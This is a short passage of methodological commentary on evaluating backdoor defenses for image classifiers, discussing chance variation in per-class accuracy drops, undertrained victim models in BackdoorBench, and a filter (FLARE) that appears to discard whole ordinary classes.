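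The largest accuracy drop among 100 classes will look bad even if every change is due to chance. If chance alone changed each class's accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, the worst class would lose about 12 or 13 points on average. The 24 to 26 points lost in the example are well above that, but the actual amount of chance variation is unknown. Applying the same repair to a model trained the same way, but without poisoned data, would provide a baseline.

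Input-Aware is also one of the three attacks whose victim models are undertrained in BackdoorBench. If the example used one of these undertrained models, the overall gain may come from extra training. On CIFAR-100, correcting the training schedule alone raised the accuracy of WaNet's twin by about six points.

The class-by-class check is at least as useful for filters. A filter that discards a whole ordinary class, as FLARE seems to have done in several of Yang and colleagues' tests, does damage that would not show up in target-class accuracy either.
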